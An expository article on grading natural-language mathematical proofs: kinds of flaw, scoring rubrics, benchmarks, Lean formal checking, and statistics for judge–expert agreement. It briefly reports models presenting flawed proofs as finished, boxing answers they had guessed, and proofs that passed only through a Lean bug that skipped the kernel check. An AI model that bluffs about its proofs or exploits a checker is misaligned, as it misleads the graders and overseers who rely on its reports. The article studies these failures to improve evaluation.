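# Reliable grading of natural-language proofs by humans and AI judges

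## What a proof grader has to decide

A mathematical proof is a deductive argument that a statement follows from a set of premises. Mathematicians nearly always write a proof as a *natural-language proof*, in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, and a reader can check it only by understanding it. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check it step by step. Grading a natural-language proof means reading it and giving it a score. A *grader* is a person who does this, and an *AI judge* is a language model instructed or trained to do it.

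Teachers grade proofs to find out what their students understand, and olympiads rank contestants by proof scores. Journal referees do much the same task with submitted papers, usually without a known solution for comparison. AI has added two large groups of people who need proofs graded. Those who build benchmarks, the problem sets used to compare models, need scores for more machine-written proofs than experts have time to read. Developers who train models to write proofs need a score for every attempt, because training reinforces the attempts that score well. This training does nothing to remove mistakes that the judge habitually misses. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, call reliable checking a bottleneck for both.

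### Every proof leaves something out

*A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* (2018) says the usual style of mathematical books and articles allows ambiguous notation, unstated assumptions and logical gaps, and leaves the reader to resolve them. Authors write this way to keep the text readable. They skip trivial algebra and elementary deductions, as *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) points out, and the skipped steps can contain errors. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that a working computer program needs a level of completeness "a couple of orders of magnitude" higher than mathematicians require of a valid proof.

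A rule for which omissions count as gaps would help. Hamami considers three in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. The first counts any step without an explicit formal derivation, but then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including those that mathematicians regard as complete. The second counts only steps for which no formal derivation is possible. Under that rule, an author could list the axioms, state the prime number theorem (a deep result about how the primes thin out) and stop without leaving a gap, because a formal derivation of that theorem exists on a computer. The third counts steps that nobody can *routinely* turn into a formal derivation. This sounds about right, but Hamami finds no clear meaning for "routinely".

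The philosopher Don Fallis, whom Hamami quotes, sorted gaps in proofs by what the author had done. The author may have worked through the missing steps and left them out because readers can rebuild them, may never have checked them, or may have in mind an argument that does not work. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) says that gaps of the last kind are always mistakes, while deliberate gaps are mostly harmless. But all three kinds can look the same to a grader. Checking a proof therefore means checking its gaps, as *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) argues, and a gap that neither the reader nor the author can fill may invalidate the proof.

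### Two arguments about divisibility

Here are two short proofs, each about any whole number n.

(a) "(n−1)n(n+1) is divisible by 6, since one factor is even and one is a multiple of 3."

(b) "n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) is divisible by 8, since one factor is even and one is a multiple of 4."

Argument (a) is fine for most purposes. Any two consecutive whole numbers include an even one, and any three include a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 2 and by 3. It is then divisible by 2 × 3 = 6 because 2 and 3 share no factor greater than 1. The author doesn't state this last reason, but most readers supply it without noticing.

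Argument (b) has the same form, and its two stated facts and its conclusion are true. It still fails as written, because 2 and 4 share a factor and the multiple of 4 may be the same number that the author counted as the even factor. For example, the product 3 × 4 × 5 has an even factor and a factor that is a multiple of 4, but it equals 60, which is not divisible by 8.

The repair is short. Of four consecutive whole numbers, two are even, and one of those two is a multiple of 4. The multiple of 4 contributes a factor of 4 and the other even number contributes a separate factor of 2, so the product of all four numbers is divisible by 8.

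A grader who checks only the conclusions will pass both arguments, and one who skims for familiar wording probably will too. A grader who tries to fill in the details will see that (a) only needs an added fact, while (b) needs the author's reason replaced with a stronger one.

### Acceptable to whom?

Competent graders who agree that a step follows can still disagree about whether a proof may skip its justification, because that also depends on the audience. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) gave eight mathematicians a five-line student proof that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. The proof goes straight from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". All eight saw that this step could be justified by the theorem that a prime that divides a product divides one of its factors. Five nevertheless called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one would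 not decide. They accepted the theorem but did not know whether the student's class had already proved it. One reasoned that it could not have, since the exercise would then be silly. A lecturer in the first week of a course on divisibility could fail argument (a) on the same grounds.

A grader's judgment also depends on who they think wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians some abbreviated proofs as a colleague's work, then told them that a student had written the same text and asked whether this changed their view. Most became more critical. Asking this encourages a change of mind, so the shift is weak evidence, but their reasons are informative. They explained that a colleague may leave a gap in a lecture for students to think about, whereas a student has to show that there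 is no hole in their understanding. Three of the nine also said they would forgive in an exam what they would mark down in homework.

Instructions for an AI judge have to specify the proof's audience. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 272 university-level problems, has two sets of criteria for each problem. The course version requires the judge to penalise a proof that uses advanced machinery without deriving it, while the expert version allows standard graduate-level theorems.

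In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) vary the grading policy by benchmark. A solution might state a difficult lemma and sketch a sensible route to it without giving a full proof. Under their olympiad policy, a missing nontrivial argument is reason to reject. Their research policy accepts expert sketches, so the same omission is minor unless someone finds a reason why the route fails. Two judges following different policies can therefore return opposite verdicts on the same text without either making an error.

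### Kinds of flaw

Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study first checked a proof's structure, meaning its starting assumptions and technique, and then its individual lines. The mathematicians immediately rejected one student proof that began by writing n as 3m, which assumes what was to be proved. A flaw in a single line takes more judgement, because its seriousness depends on what else in the proof relies on that line.

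An *invalid step* is one whose conclusion does not follow from the reasons given, as in (b), though the conclusion may still be true. A *gap* is a place where the reasons are missing. Nie and colleagues consider a gap serious if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill it in by standard methods. They also warn the judge not to confuse the two flaws, because a missing explanation does not show that the claim is false. *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trains a small model to write proofs, makes a similar distinction in its instructions to the judge. When the judge finds a gap, it notes it, assumes that the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest. If it finds an error that breaks the chain of logic, it must state that this line of reasoning fails.

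Some false statements do not invalidate a proof. Suppose proof (a) also included the claim that the product is never divisible by 12. The claim is false (2 × 3 × 4 = 24), but the proof does not use it, so a grader can strike it out. This is one reason to keep reading after the first mistake. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate whole proofs because machine-written ones often contain a minor slip well before the serious error. The experts marked an error as fatal if it invalidated the whole argument and as recoverable if a small correction would fix it.

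*Poor exposition*, such as clumsy notation or bad layout, makes a proof hard to read without making it wrong. The professors in *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs* (2016) differed in how much attention they paid to exposition but agreed that it should count for little in the score. But one of Weber's mathematicians called a proof invalid because its first three lines were awkward, while the other seven accepted it.

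Argument (b) is hard to grade because it rests entirely on an invalid inference that one extra observation would repair. It would fail under the policy that Nie and colleagues use for problems from the Putnam, a North American undergraduate competition, where a confirmed mathematical error is grounds for rejection. It might well pass under their research policy, which allows a local mistake if a reader can correct it without changing the core of the proof.

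### From flaws to scores

The simplest scale has two values, correct and incorrect. The grader has to choose a single cutoff for all of the cases above, and a nearly finished proof gets the same score as a blank page.

Olympiads commonly grade proofs in whole points from 0 to 7. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) used this scale for *ProofBench*, a set of 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems, and converted scores from the Putnam, which uses 0 to 10. Their graders had a *reference solution*, which is a correct proof for comparison, and a *marking scheme*, which lists how many points each step earns or loses on a particular problem. A marking scheme is one kind of *rubric*, a written set of criteria for assigning scores.

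One of their marking schemes is for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. A contestant earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for a counting argument that finds two related polynomials with a zero coefficient in the same position, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and 2 for proving that its roots therefore cannot all be real and distinct. A solution that stops after the counting argument gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last part gets at most 5. Merely stating relevant theorems earns nothing. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues say in their conference slides that without such a scheme, partial credit is highly subjective and inconsistent across solutions.

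Other scales attach a description to each of a few levels. Gonzalez and colleagues use six:

| Score | What the grader finds |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | A rigorous proof that justifies every nontrivial step |
| 0.9 | Correct logic, with a missing edge case or a thin explanation |
| 0.75 | A small mistake that does not spread |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium one that affects later steps |
| 0.25 | An early error that spreads, or little understanding |
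| 0 | A completely wrong proof, a proof of something else, or invented facts |

A grader gives 0.9 for a weakness in the explanation and 0.75 for a mistake in the mathematics. Although the scores are close, the grader must decide which kind of flaw the proof has before choosing between them.

### Agreement and correctness

A trustworthy grade is both reliable and accurate. *Reliability* is how closely the scores from repeated or independent gradings of the same proof agree. *Accuracy* is how closely the score matches the proof's actual quality. Two graders who both pass (b) because it resembles (a) agree perfectly, but both are wrong. Graders can also disagree for reasons that more careful reading would not resolve. Weber's mathematicians, for example, split over the student proof because nobody had told them what the class knew.

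A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Kong and colleagues tested AI judges in July 2026 on proofs that experts had annotated. GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 55.1% when its analysis also had to match the errors the experts had found.

In practice, researchers estimate accuracy by comparing scores with expert grades, which themselves contain errors. Nie and colleagues re-examined *Hard2Verify*, a benchmark of 200 machine-written solutions with expert labels on every step. They found that five of the 42 solutions that counted as valid under these labels were invalid, and a human expert independently confirmed the changes. One of the five concerned a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution claimed that every cut must run all the way across, leaving parallel strips. A wide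 rectangle above two narrow ones is a counterexample, because the cut between the narrow ones stops at the wide one. Another of the five omitted half of the required proof, a part that fills a page in the official solution. Under the original labels, a judge that correctly rejected these five solutions would have been marked wrong on each.

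## Choosing what to check: the answer, the written proof or a formal proof

Reading proofs is slow, so people who evaluate mathematics often compare a numerical answer with the known one, or have a computer check a formal proof if someone has written one. These checks take different amounts of work, and a solution can pass one but fail another.

### Checking the answer

Answer checking is almost entirely automatic. The main difficulty is that equal answers can look different, such as 1/√2 and √2/2. MathArena, a platform where researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT test models on recent problems, compared answers with algebra software until August 2026. It then switched to an AI judge because the answers had become too complicated for the software. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran the new judge on all their earlier research-level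 answer questions and found that it matched the correct label on 99.65% of responses.

Many problems ask only for a proof, so they have no final answer to compare. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, given positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every large enough odd n.

Benchmark builders sometimes convert a proof problem into one with an answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) does this in its IneqMath benchmark. For example, a problem that asks for a proof that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b might become one that asks for the largest constant C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds.

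A solver can get the converted problem right without proving anything. Trying a = b = 1 shows that C cannot exceed 2. A few more pairs suggest that 2 always works, and C = 2 is the correct answer. But examples alone cannot show that 2 works for every pair, which takes an argument such as expanding (√a − √b)² ≥ 0. An answer checker gives the guess and the proof the same score. For this reason, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the final answer a limited proxy in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*

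### How often a right answer comes with a bad proof

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) compared how often models get the answer right with how often they get both the answer and the proof right. They used 112 MathArena problems from four 2025 competitions that score only answers. For each model, they collected solutions that reached the correct answer, rerunning the model if necessary, and former olympiad contestants marked each accompanying proof as correct or incorrect. The researchers then used these marks to estimate how often each model would get both right.

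Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be valid. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of its answers came with a correct proof. (The two o3 figures fit together if the 59.5% is a share of all its answers, right and wrong. Its answer accuracy would then be somewhere between 85% and 90%.)

These two models and o4-mini had similar scores when only their answers were checked. Checking the proofs lowered models' scores by different proportions, so answer checking can rank models in the wrong order, and no single discount can correct its scores. For example, if one model gets 88% of answers right but loses 29 points once proofs count, and another gets 85% and loses 8, the second model leads by 77% to 59%, which a reader could not have predicted from the answer scores.

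A discount measured on one set of problems may not apply to another either. In the same experiment, the share of incorrect proofs was larger for harder problems and, among the four main subjects, largest for geometry.

### The early evidence

Researchers had suspected such a gap since at least March 2025, when *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested models on that year's USAMO within hours of the problems' release. Leading models already rivalled top human contestants in competitions that score only answers. The study eventually tested eleven models, each with four attempts at all six problems. Two experts independently scored every solution from 0 to 7.

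The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with an average of 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. None of the other seven models averaged more than 2 points. Even the leaders earned most of their points on the two easiest problems.

Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training on final answers. In that kind of training, developers usually tell models to box the answer so that a program can find it. Many models boxed an answer even on USAMO problems that didn't ask for one. Problem 5 asks for all positive integers k with a certain property, and the model QwQ correctly worked out that these are the even numbers. It then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed "2". An answer checker would have rejected the solution even though the model had found the right set.

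Models also generalized from a few small cases without proof, a shortcut that often works when only the final answer is graded. Their solutions almost always presented the problem as solved, so a grader could not treat a model's confidence as evidence of correctness. Human contestants, by contrast, usually know when they have failed, as Petrov and colleagues point out.

IneqMath provided a larger comparison, though AI judges did the grading. Sheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists write 200 new test problems and ran 29 models on them. One judge checked the answer, and four others each looked for one kind of flaw: arguing from special cases, skipping logical steps, approximating without justification, or miscalculating. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all five judges.

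Scores fell by up to 65.5 percentage points when the four flaw judges were added. OpenAI's o1 had a combined score of 8%, and raising its output limit from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) made no difference. Larger models got more answers right, but their combined scores were little better. Judge errors may account for some of the drop. On solutions that people had labelled, three of the four flaw judges were between 91% and 96% accurate, but the one that looked for miscalculations was only 71% accurate.

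### Has the gap narrowed?

AI models' scores on olympiad proofs have risen sharply since 2025. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the best publicly available model it tested on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) scored below 40%, although Dekoninck and colleagues note that a special version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level that year. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on MathArena's test of that year's USAMO, as Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That is 40 points out of 42, compared with a best score of 12.6 a year earlier. The problems were different, and the grading had changed so that a panel of AI judges scored the solutions before the MathArena team reviewed all of them by hand. Neither difference could plausibly account for a rise of 27 points.

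MathArena has since retired its competition benchmarks because models could solve nearly all the problems and might have seen them in training. It lists no evaluation of the 2026 IMO. Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, ran its own evaluation, with graders who did not know which model had written which proof. Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. This was the best of several attempts, and Cline warns that a result on so few problems is not a stable estimate.

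These scores cover only proofs, so they do not repeat the Open Proof Corpus comparison of answers and proofs on the same problems. Research-level results are less complete. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck and colleagues test models in three ways on material from recent mathematics papers. ArXivMath has questions with a final answer, and ArXivLean requires formal proofs. In BrokenArXiv, a model is asked to try to prove a false statement. The model earns 3 points for recognising that the statement is false, 2 for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the statement, 1 for quietly changing the statement, and 0 for claiming a proof. The AI judge does not have to follow the mathematics, because any claimed proof must be wrong.

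| Model, September 2026 editions | Final answers | False statements | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 82.7% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.7% | 49.7% | 39.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.2% | 63.5% | 17.0% |

The columns use different problems, so subtracting one from another does not measure a gap, but the rankings are still informative. Gemini 4 Argon beats Opus 5.5 on answers. On false statements, it scores 27 points lower than Opus 5.5 and below the 66.7% that a model would get by always declining to give a proof. Opus 5.5 ranks third on answers but first on formal proofs. Choosing a model by its answers is therefore risky if the job is to write proofs.

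The best models are now much less likely to present a bad proof as finished, however, which makes a grader's work easier. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses on the August edition of BrokenArXiv and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and reported being unable to prove it in the other 91. Models' written proofs of research problems were still well short of olympiad standards in mid-2026. When paid experts read them, the result was a C–, as Scientific American reported in June in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

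### What a formal proof settles

To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem in Lean's language. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks whether every step follows. The proof either passes or fails, and any gap makes it fail, so nobody has to judge whether a gap is acceptable.

In 2025, requiring formal proofs excluded most of what models could prove in prose. The Open Proof Corpus includes 114 Putnam competition problems that also exist in Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct prose proofs for almost 83% of them, while Goedel-Prover-V2, the best formal model in the comparison, proved fewer than 19%. Formal proving has advanced quickly since then. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 produced machine-checked proofs for 47.2% of ArXivLean's 53 statements, all of which come from new research. One statement from the June edition is that 840 equal spheres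 in twelve-dimensional space can all touch a central sphere in infinitely many essentially different arrangements. A reviewer keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean, so the 47.2% does not describe research mathematics in general. Without that selection, models score near zero.

The kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which often doesn't mean the same as the original problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems in all. Its automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases a checker established the defect with certainty, for example by finding a counterexample. The counts include several versions of the same benchmark, so they are not error rates, but they show that faulty statements are common.

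Some faults are omissions. One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, and the Lean version left out the equality cases. Other faults come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The identity n − 1 + 1 = n is then false for n = 0, because 0 − 1 gives 0 and adding 1 gives 1.

A fault can also make a theorem trivially true. One problem about a smallest period included the assumption that no smaller number was a period. Nothing could satisfy this assumption, because 0 always counts as a period under the Lean definition. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could pass without doing any of the intended mathematics.

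Such faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable, and two proving models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other two. In the ProofNet benchmark, some statements were weaker than the originals, and repairing them lowered the pass rates.

Faulty statements can mislead mathematicians as well as benchmark builders. The AI system Aristotle found a valid but trivial formal proof of Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

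The software around the kernel can also let errors through. A bug in older versions of Lean allowed one command to report success when the kernel had not checked the theorem in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and MathArena now uses a stricter checking tool that also prevents a model from altering the meaning of the theorem.

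### Do prose proofs still need grading?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that benchmarks for grading prose proofs measure a skill that will soon be unnecessary. People turn to AI judges because they cannot check a long argument line by line. Once the argument is in Lean, the kernel can check it without relying on any model's opinion. In Miranda's account, the bottleneck is writing a faithful formal statement, which is harder than finding a proof of it. The judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the one that people meant.

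Miranda's main example is QEDBench, the university-level benchmark. QEDBench used more than 1,000 hours of expert grading and rejected Lean because of the annotation cost. Miranda replies that, as a result, it measures the part that Lean handles "for free" and skips the part that needs judgement.

MathArena's history supports some of this. *Proof or Bluff?* and the Open Proof Corpus both relied on human graders, but researchers from the same group chose Lean for research-level proofs. They say that human grading is slow and expensive and that AI judges may be biased on such difficult material.

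But only the kernel's check is nearly free. The MathArena team updates ArXivLean every three months, rather than monthly like its other two research benchmarks, because formalisation is expensive. An author who knows Lean compares each formal statement with its source. Some recent proving systems cost more than $50 per problem. Expert reading is expensive too. Scientific American reports that the graders in the June test spent two days together at Harvard. Which route costs less depends on how hard the theorem is to state in Lean and how many proofs of it need checking, since one reviewed statement can be reused for thousands of attempts, while each prose proof has to be read separately.

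Requiring formal proofs also leaves out some kinds of mathematics, because statements must be concise enough to write in Lean, as Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge in *Beyond Benchmarks*. This objection was stronger in 2025, when a test that accepted only Lean proofs would have missed most of the Putnam problems that models could solve in prose.

Judging whether a formal statement matches the informal one is also hard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 pairs of informal and formal statements from 92 problems and asked it to look for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real, so a person would have had to sort through many false reports. Newer models may do better. Miranda would, reasonably, take this as a reason to build benchmarks for the task. The result also means that moving to Lean replaces one unreliable judgement with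 another, though the new one concerns a much shorter text.

The objection from teaching still applies even if formalisation becomes easy and complete. Argument (b) gave a bad reason for the true claim that n(n+1)(n+2)(n+3) is divisible by 8. An AI agent could prove that theorem in Lean, and the kernel would accept the proof, but the teacher already knew the theorem was true and would learn nothing about the student's reasoning. If the agent instead translated the student's text and silently repaired the flaw, the kernel would accept a proof that the student did not write. A failed translation would not be much use either. As Petrov and colleagues note, one minor error is enough for a formal checker to reject mostly correct reasoning, and the student may deserve most of the marks.

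A referee is in a similar position when a paper's proof exists only in prose. A new formal proof would establish the theorem, but other mathematicians may want to reuse the paper's method, so they need to know whether the printed argument works. Miranda is right if people only want to know whether a theorem is true, but a person or an AI still has to read a particular text to determine whether it proves the theorem.

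### Which check suits which purpose

| Purpose | What to check | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Following progress on problems that end in a value | The answer | Do not use the scores to rank models as proof writers |
| Comparing how well models write proofs | The written proofs | Use graders or judges whose accuracy is known |
| Finding out whether a model bluffs | Its responses to false statements | A high score does not show that its other proofs are sound |
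| Establishing that a new theorem is true | A formal proof, where someone can write one | Have an expert compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original |
| Marking students or refereeing a paper | The written proof | Settle in advance what the author may leave out |
| Training a model to write proofs | Formal proofs for work in Lean, written proofs for work in prose | Rewarding answers alone encourages guessing from small cases |

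Graders can also combine checks. When a proof problem has a known answer, it makes sense to compare the answers first and carefully read only the solutions that got it right. A wrong answer normally rules out full marks, but QwQ's boxed "2" is a reason to glance at the text before giving a zero.

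## Measuring agreement between graders

Researchers can use any of about ten statistics to measure how closely a judge's grades match expert grades, and a judge that does well on one can do badly on another. Readers can calculate most of these statistics by hand from a small invented example.

Suppose experts read 100 proofs and pass 30. A judge passes 27 of those 30 and 14 of the 70 that the experts failed.

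| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 27 | 14 | 41 |
| Judge fails | 3 | 56 | 59 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of proofs on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (27 + 56) / 100 = 83%.

Part of that is luck. If the judge handed out its 41 passes at random, it would match an expert pass on 0.41 × 0.30 = 12.3% of the proofs and an expert fail on 0.59 × 0.70 = 41.3%. Chance alone therefore produces 53.6% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to 100% the judge covers:

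kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.63

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Agreement and kappa both combine two kinds of mistake. The *false pass rate* is the share of bad proofs that the judge accepts, 14/70 = 20%. The *false fail rate* is the share of good proofs that it rejects, 3/30 = 10%. A stricter judge that made 3 false passes and 14 false fails would also agree with the experts 83% of the time, and its kappa would be lower, at 0.55. Yet someone who must avoid accepting bad proofs should prefer it, because 16 of the 19 proofs it passes (84%) are good, compared with 27 of the first judge's 41 (66%).

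Verbal labels can hide this too. *BLUEX v2* (2026), which tests AI grading on Brazilian university entrance exams, uses a common convention of calling a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". The lenient judge's kappa falls in that range, even though a third of the proofs it passes are bad.

Readers also need to check the denominator of a published error rate. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) lists "false accepts" of 8.7% for a judge that accepts a proof only if all eight of its votes find no error. This is a share of the proofs that the judge accepted, of which human graders accepted the other 91.3%. The other figures in the same table imply a false pass rate of about 7%. The two rates are close in that study because nearly half of its proofs are good. In the example, the share of accepted proofs that are bad is 14/41 = 34%, while the false pass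 rate is 20%.

### When good proofs are rare

If the lenient judge still passes 20% of bad proofs and fails 10% of good ones, but only 3% of the proofs are good, then 1,000 proofs include 30 good ones and 970 bad ones. The judge passes 27 of the good proofs and 194 of the bad ones, so only 27 of the 221 proofs it passes, about 12%, are good.

The judge is no worse at reading either kind of proof. It simply has many more bad proofs to be wrong about. Kappa falls from 0.63 to 0.17, so kappa also depends on the *base rate*, the share of good proofs in the set. If b is the base rate, then

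share of passes that are good = b × (1 − false fail rate) / (b × (1 − false fail rate) + (1 − b) × false pass rate)

If 3% of proofs are good, the false pass rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.3% for 90% of passed proofs to be good. Eliminating false fails would only raise that share from 12% to 13%.

This matters to anyone who runs a model many times on hard problems and relies on a judge to pick out the good proofs. If a developer trained a model on this judge's passes, about seven in eight of the rewarded proofs would be bad. The judge's rejections are still useful, since 776 of the 779 proofs it fails are bad. An expert who reads only the 221 passes skips almost four-fifths of the proofs and misses three good ones.

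If the error rates are known, researchers can also correct the judge's overall pass rate:

true share of good proofs = (judge's pass rate − false pass rate) / (1 − false pass rate − false fail rate)

For the original 100 proofs, this gives (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 30%, the correct pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a calibration set graded by both humans and the judge. When good proofs are rare, a small error in the estimated false pass rate can cause a large relative error in the corrected pass rate. With a measured pass rate of 22.1%, a false pass rate of 20% gives the right answer, 3%. An estimate of 22% would give almost zero, and an estimate of 18% would give nearly 6%. A calibration set with 70 bad proofs is too small to distinguish between these estimates, because the standard error of the false pass rate is about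 5 percentage points. The confidence interval for the corrected pass rate therefore has to include uncertainty from both the calibration set and the proofs being scored.

All of this assumes that the error rates carry over to the new proofs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that error rates generally don't carry over from one AI agent to another, because a judge's errors can depend on what it reads. For example, a judge may catch the obvious nonsense in a weak model's bad proofs but miss the one subtle flaw in a strong model's. The safest course is to have experts grade a random sample of the proofs that the judge will actually score.

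### A rule that fails every proof

The same problem occurs in real data. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 model-written olympiad solutions with human scores. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) used a random sample of 200 of these solutions and counted a score of 6 or 7 as a pass. A rule that fails every proof agrees with the humans on 71.5% of the sample, but its kappa is 0 because chance agreement is also 71.5%.

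This baseline varies with the data. It is 65.9% on the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench and 78.4% on the 435 competition solutions in ProofBench, so a judge with 80% agreement would be well above it on the first and barely above it on the second. Some judges score below the baseline. On an Open Proof Corpus test set where 36% of the proofs are correct, failing every proof would score 64%, while Dekoninck and colleagues measured 61.4% for GPT-4.1.

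A judge can behave differently on two proof sets even when its percent agreement is nearly the same on both. Grayzel ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the same instructions on both olympiad sets. Agreement was 87.3% on IMO-GradingBench and 87.8% on ProofBench, but kappa fell from 0.717 to 0.609 because the judge rejected 19% of the good proofs in IMO-GradingBench and 39% of those in ProofBench. Percent agreement barely changed because ProofBench has fewer good proofs to reject.

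### Scores out of seven

On a point scale, disagreements have a size. Let d be the judge's score minus the expert score for one proof. Then

- *mean absolute error* = the average size of d, ignoring its sign
- *bias* = the average of d, so a positive value means that the judge is too generous
- *within-one agreement* = the share of proofs for which d is −1, 0 or 1
- *quadratic weighted kappa* = 1 − (average of d²) / (average of d² expected by chance)

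The chance term in the last formula comes from pairing the judge's scores with the experts' scores at random. Squaring the difference between scores makes a six-point disagreement count 36 times as much as a one-point one.

The 100 proofs can show how these measures differ. Suppose a pass means 6 or 7 points, and the experts and the judge both give 7 to the 27 proofs they both pass and 0 to the 56 they both fail. The three good proofs that the judge fails get 7 from the experts and 5 from the judge. The 14 false passes might be near misses that get 5 from the experts and 6 from the judge, or worthless proofs that get 0 from the experts and 7 from the judge.

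| Measure | False passes are near misses | False passes are worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail agreement | 83% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa on pass/fail | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| Bias | +0.08 | +0.92 |
| Within-one agreement | 97% | 83% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The pass/fail measures treat a judge that rounds 5 up to 6 the same as one that gives full marks to nonsense. Such near misses are common. Grayzel's strictest rule, which required three judges to pass a proof, still produced 45 false passes on IMO-GradingBench, and humans had given 32 of those proofs a 4 or 5. The judges could not give those scores because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 or 7. Luong and colleagues calculate that even a perfect grader limited to these four scores would have a mean absolute error of 3.9% on their benchmark.

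The point measures can also hide disagreement. Within-one agreement counts a 5 and a 6 as a match even when the pass mark lies between them. Generous and harsh errors cancel out in the bias. When Ma and colleagues gave the model o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, its bias was only −0.008 points, but its scores were off by 0.964 points on average.

Mean absolute error depends heavily on which proofs are in the set. ProofGrader, the main judge that Ma and colleagues built, had an error of 0.926 on ProofBench. On an easier set of proofs by two weaker models, about 70% of which deserved 0, its error fell to 0.431 and its within-one agreement rose from 77.7% to 93.1%. The experts' average score for the easier set was 0.85, so a rule that gave every proof 0 would have had a mean absolute error of 0.85 there, lower than ProofGrader's 0.926 on ProofBench.

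Quadratic weighted kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, but a few large disagreements can lower it sharply, and like Cohen's kappa, it depends on the mix of proofs. The same graders can look excellent or mediocre depending on which statistic is used. Two experts who graded 48 solutions for Ospanov and colleagues gave exactly the same score on 58% of them and were within one point of each other on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

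### Rankings and averages

Sometimes only the order of the scores matters, for example when a judge has to choose the best of several attempts. *Rank correlation* measures how well two orderings match. One version, Kendall's tau-b, looks at every pair of proofs. If C is the number of pairs that the judge and the experts put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂))

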